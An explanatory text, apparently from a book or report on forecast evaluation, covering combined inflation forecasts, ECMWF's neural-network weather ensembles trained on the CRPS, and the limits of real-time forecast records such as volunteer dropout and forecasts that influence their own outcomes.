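A forecaster who knew nothing about inflation and gave each of the 11 ranges the same probability would score 2.40. The median forecaster did only modestly better than that, and the worst did worse. Overconfidence is the likely cause. Forecasters sometimes gave zero probability to the range where inflation ended up, which would make the log score infinite. Diebold and colleagues replaced those zeros with 1%, so the table understates the true penalties.

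The simple average beat every individual forecaster, and the optimal pool beat the simple average by 0.10, or about 10% more probability on what happened. The optimal pool used only three or four forecasters at a time. Versions with a penalty for unequal weights scored 1.86 and 1.87, but Diebold and colleagues set the strength of the penalty with hindsight.

Equal weights usually do better than this when records are short. Diebold and colleagues simulated 20 forecasters over 20 periods and found that when all were equally skilled, the simple average scored 1.15 and the optimal pool 1.31 (lower is better). When half of them received much poorer information, the simple average scored 1.64 and the pool 1.29. The survey result fits the second case better, which suggests that some of the European forecasters were consistently worse than others.

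Combining also changed the calibration differently before and after the financial crisis. Up to 2007, the PIT histogram of the simple average sloped upwards because inflation was repeatedly higher than forecast. The best small averages shifted probability from 1.0–1.5% to 1.5–2.5%. From 2008, the histogram of the simple average was closer to a U shape because its forecasts were too narrow. The best small averages then shifted probability from the middle to below 0.5% and above 3%, and their histogram was flatter, though still not uniform.

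Since linear pooling widens forecasts, many of the individual distributions after 2008 must have been far too narrow for their average to remain so.

### Machine-learned weather ensembles

Weather services have the longest real-time records. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that has collected ensembles from 13 forecasting centres since October 2006. For most of that time, every ensemble came from a physical model of the atmosphere. ECMWF now also runs ensembles from neural networks trained on decades of past weather.

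The first such networks gave a single forecast. Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this forecast was too smooth. This happened because the networks were trained on squared error. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two cases, a weak storm smeared over both tracks. Running several networks of this kind gives an ensemble with too little spread.

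Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a network on the CRPS instead. A training step works as follows:

1. Start two or four copies of the network from the same state of the atmosphere, and give each copy its own random noise.
2. Let every copy forecast the weather six hours ahead. In later stages of training, the copies continue from their own forecasts for up to 72 hours.
3. Compute the CRPS of this small ensemble against what happened, with the correction for ensemble size.
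4. Adjust the network's weights, which all the copies share, to lower the score.

With two members, the corrected CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. The network can't lower its score by always placing one member high and the other low, because the copies share the same weights and have independent noise. It gets the best average score by turning the noise into draws from the true distribution. If the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, two identical members at the mean score 0.80 on average, two independent draws from the true distribution score 0.56, and two draws from a distribution twice as wide score 0.66. The independent noise also protects against the misleadingly good scores described earlier.

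If one of two ensemble members matches the outcome exactly, the corrected score does not penalize the other, however far off it is. Numerical rounding during training makes such exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore combine 95% of the corrected score with 5% of the uncorrected one, which adds a small penalty for the distant member.

A comparison of 50-member ensembles from the network and from ECMWF's physical model covered forecasts from February to September 2024, after the end of the training data. The network's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables. It did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training. At the finer of two resolutions, it forecast precipitation better for about the first eight days and worse after that.

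The network's ensemble was also overdispersed outside the tropics for several variables. Lang and colleagues suspect that the perturbations to the starting conditions are too large for the network, because ECMWF chose their size to suit the physical model, which makes larger errors. EMOS could correct the overdispersion afterwards by multiplying the ensemble variance by a coefficient below 1.

The operational version, AIFS ENS, has issued forecasts with 51 members since 1 July 2025, alongside the physical ensemble. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20%. In a later newsletter, ECMWF put the typical reduction in medium-range errors at 5–15%. For precipitation the reduction is about 10%, equivalent to having the same accuracy half a day to a day earlier. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that a run takes under a minute on one graphics processor, which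 makes much larger ensembles feasible. The network still needs the physical model's analysis of the current weather as a starting point.

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced an experimental model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead (ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026)). It moves forward in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so errors build up over fewer steps. From week 2 to week 6, it matches the physical ensemble's probabilistic skill and has markedly smaller systematic biases. Its forecasts of one component of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain and wind, also stay useful for about eight days longer.

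Smaller biases have limited benefit at this range because forecasters usually publish departures from the model's own long-run average, which already removes most of the bias. When Lang and colleagues scored forecasts this way in their earlier tests, the network's advantage over the physical model nearly vanished after the third week.

The new model still has a short real-time record. The precipitation forecasts it has issued since July 2025 for about four weeks ahead were close to those of the physical ensemble. Using data for 29 November, it forecast that Christmas week in 2026 would be about 1 °C warmer than normal across much of Europe.

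### Volunteers, few events and feedback

The Forecast Hub let volunteer teams join, leave and change their models as they liked. A team that gave up after a few bad months would not have met the 60% rule, so the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored may be better than the typical entrant. The same may be true of the 18 European forecasters who remained out of 103. The trained ensemble for cases had relied heavily on one model, LNQ-ens1, until its team stopped submitting in June 2021, just before the Delta wave.

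A real-time record also makes it hard to tell why a model did well. Four of the seven best individual models of COVID-19 deaths used data beyond reported cases, hospitalizations and deaths, but the teams differed in many other ways, and no one ran the same model with and without the extra data. A backtest is better for finding out why a model did well, because the analyst can change one feature at a time.

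Teams submitted or replaced about 6% of the Hub forecasts more than 24 hours after the deadline, so some may not have preceded their outcomes. The teams attested that they were correcting errors in their code and had used no newer data.

A large set of forecasts may cover only a few events. The 79 weeks and 50 states give 3,950 outcomes at each horizon, but these come from about four national waves, in which outcomes in neighbouring states rose and fell together. The European survey covers one financial crisis. Sudden warmings of the stratosphere, which affect the weather for weeks, are so rare that ECMWF kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of the training data to test its sub-seasonal model.

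Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If officials respond to a forecast of 1,000 deaths by closing schools, and 600 people die, the forecast scores badly even though it may have been right about what would have happened had schools stayed open. The Hub asked for forecasts that accounted for every possible response, but most models assumed particular policies and behaviour. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts have the same problem by design, since the Bank raises interest rates when it expects too much inflation. In 2022 it raised them further than its forecasts had assumed, which made the forecast error smaller than it would otherwise have been. Weather forecasts do not have this problem, because publishing them does not change the weather.
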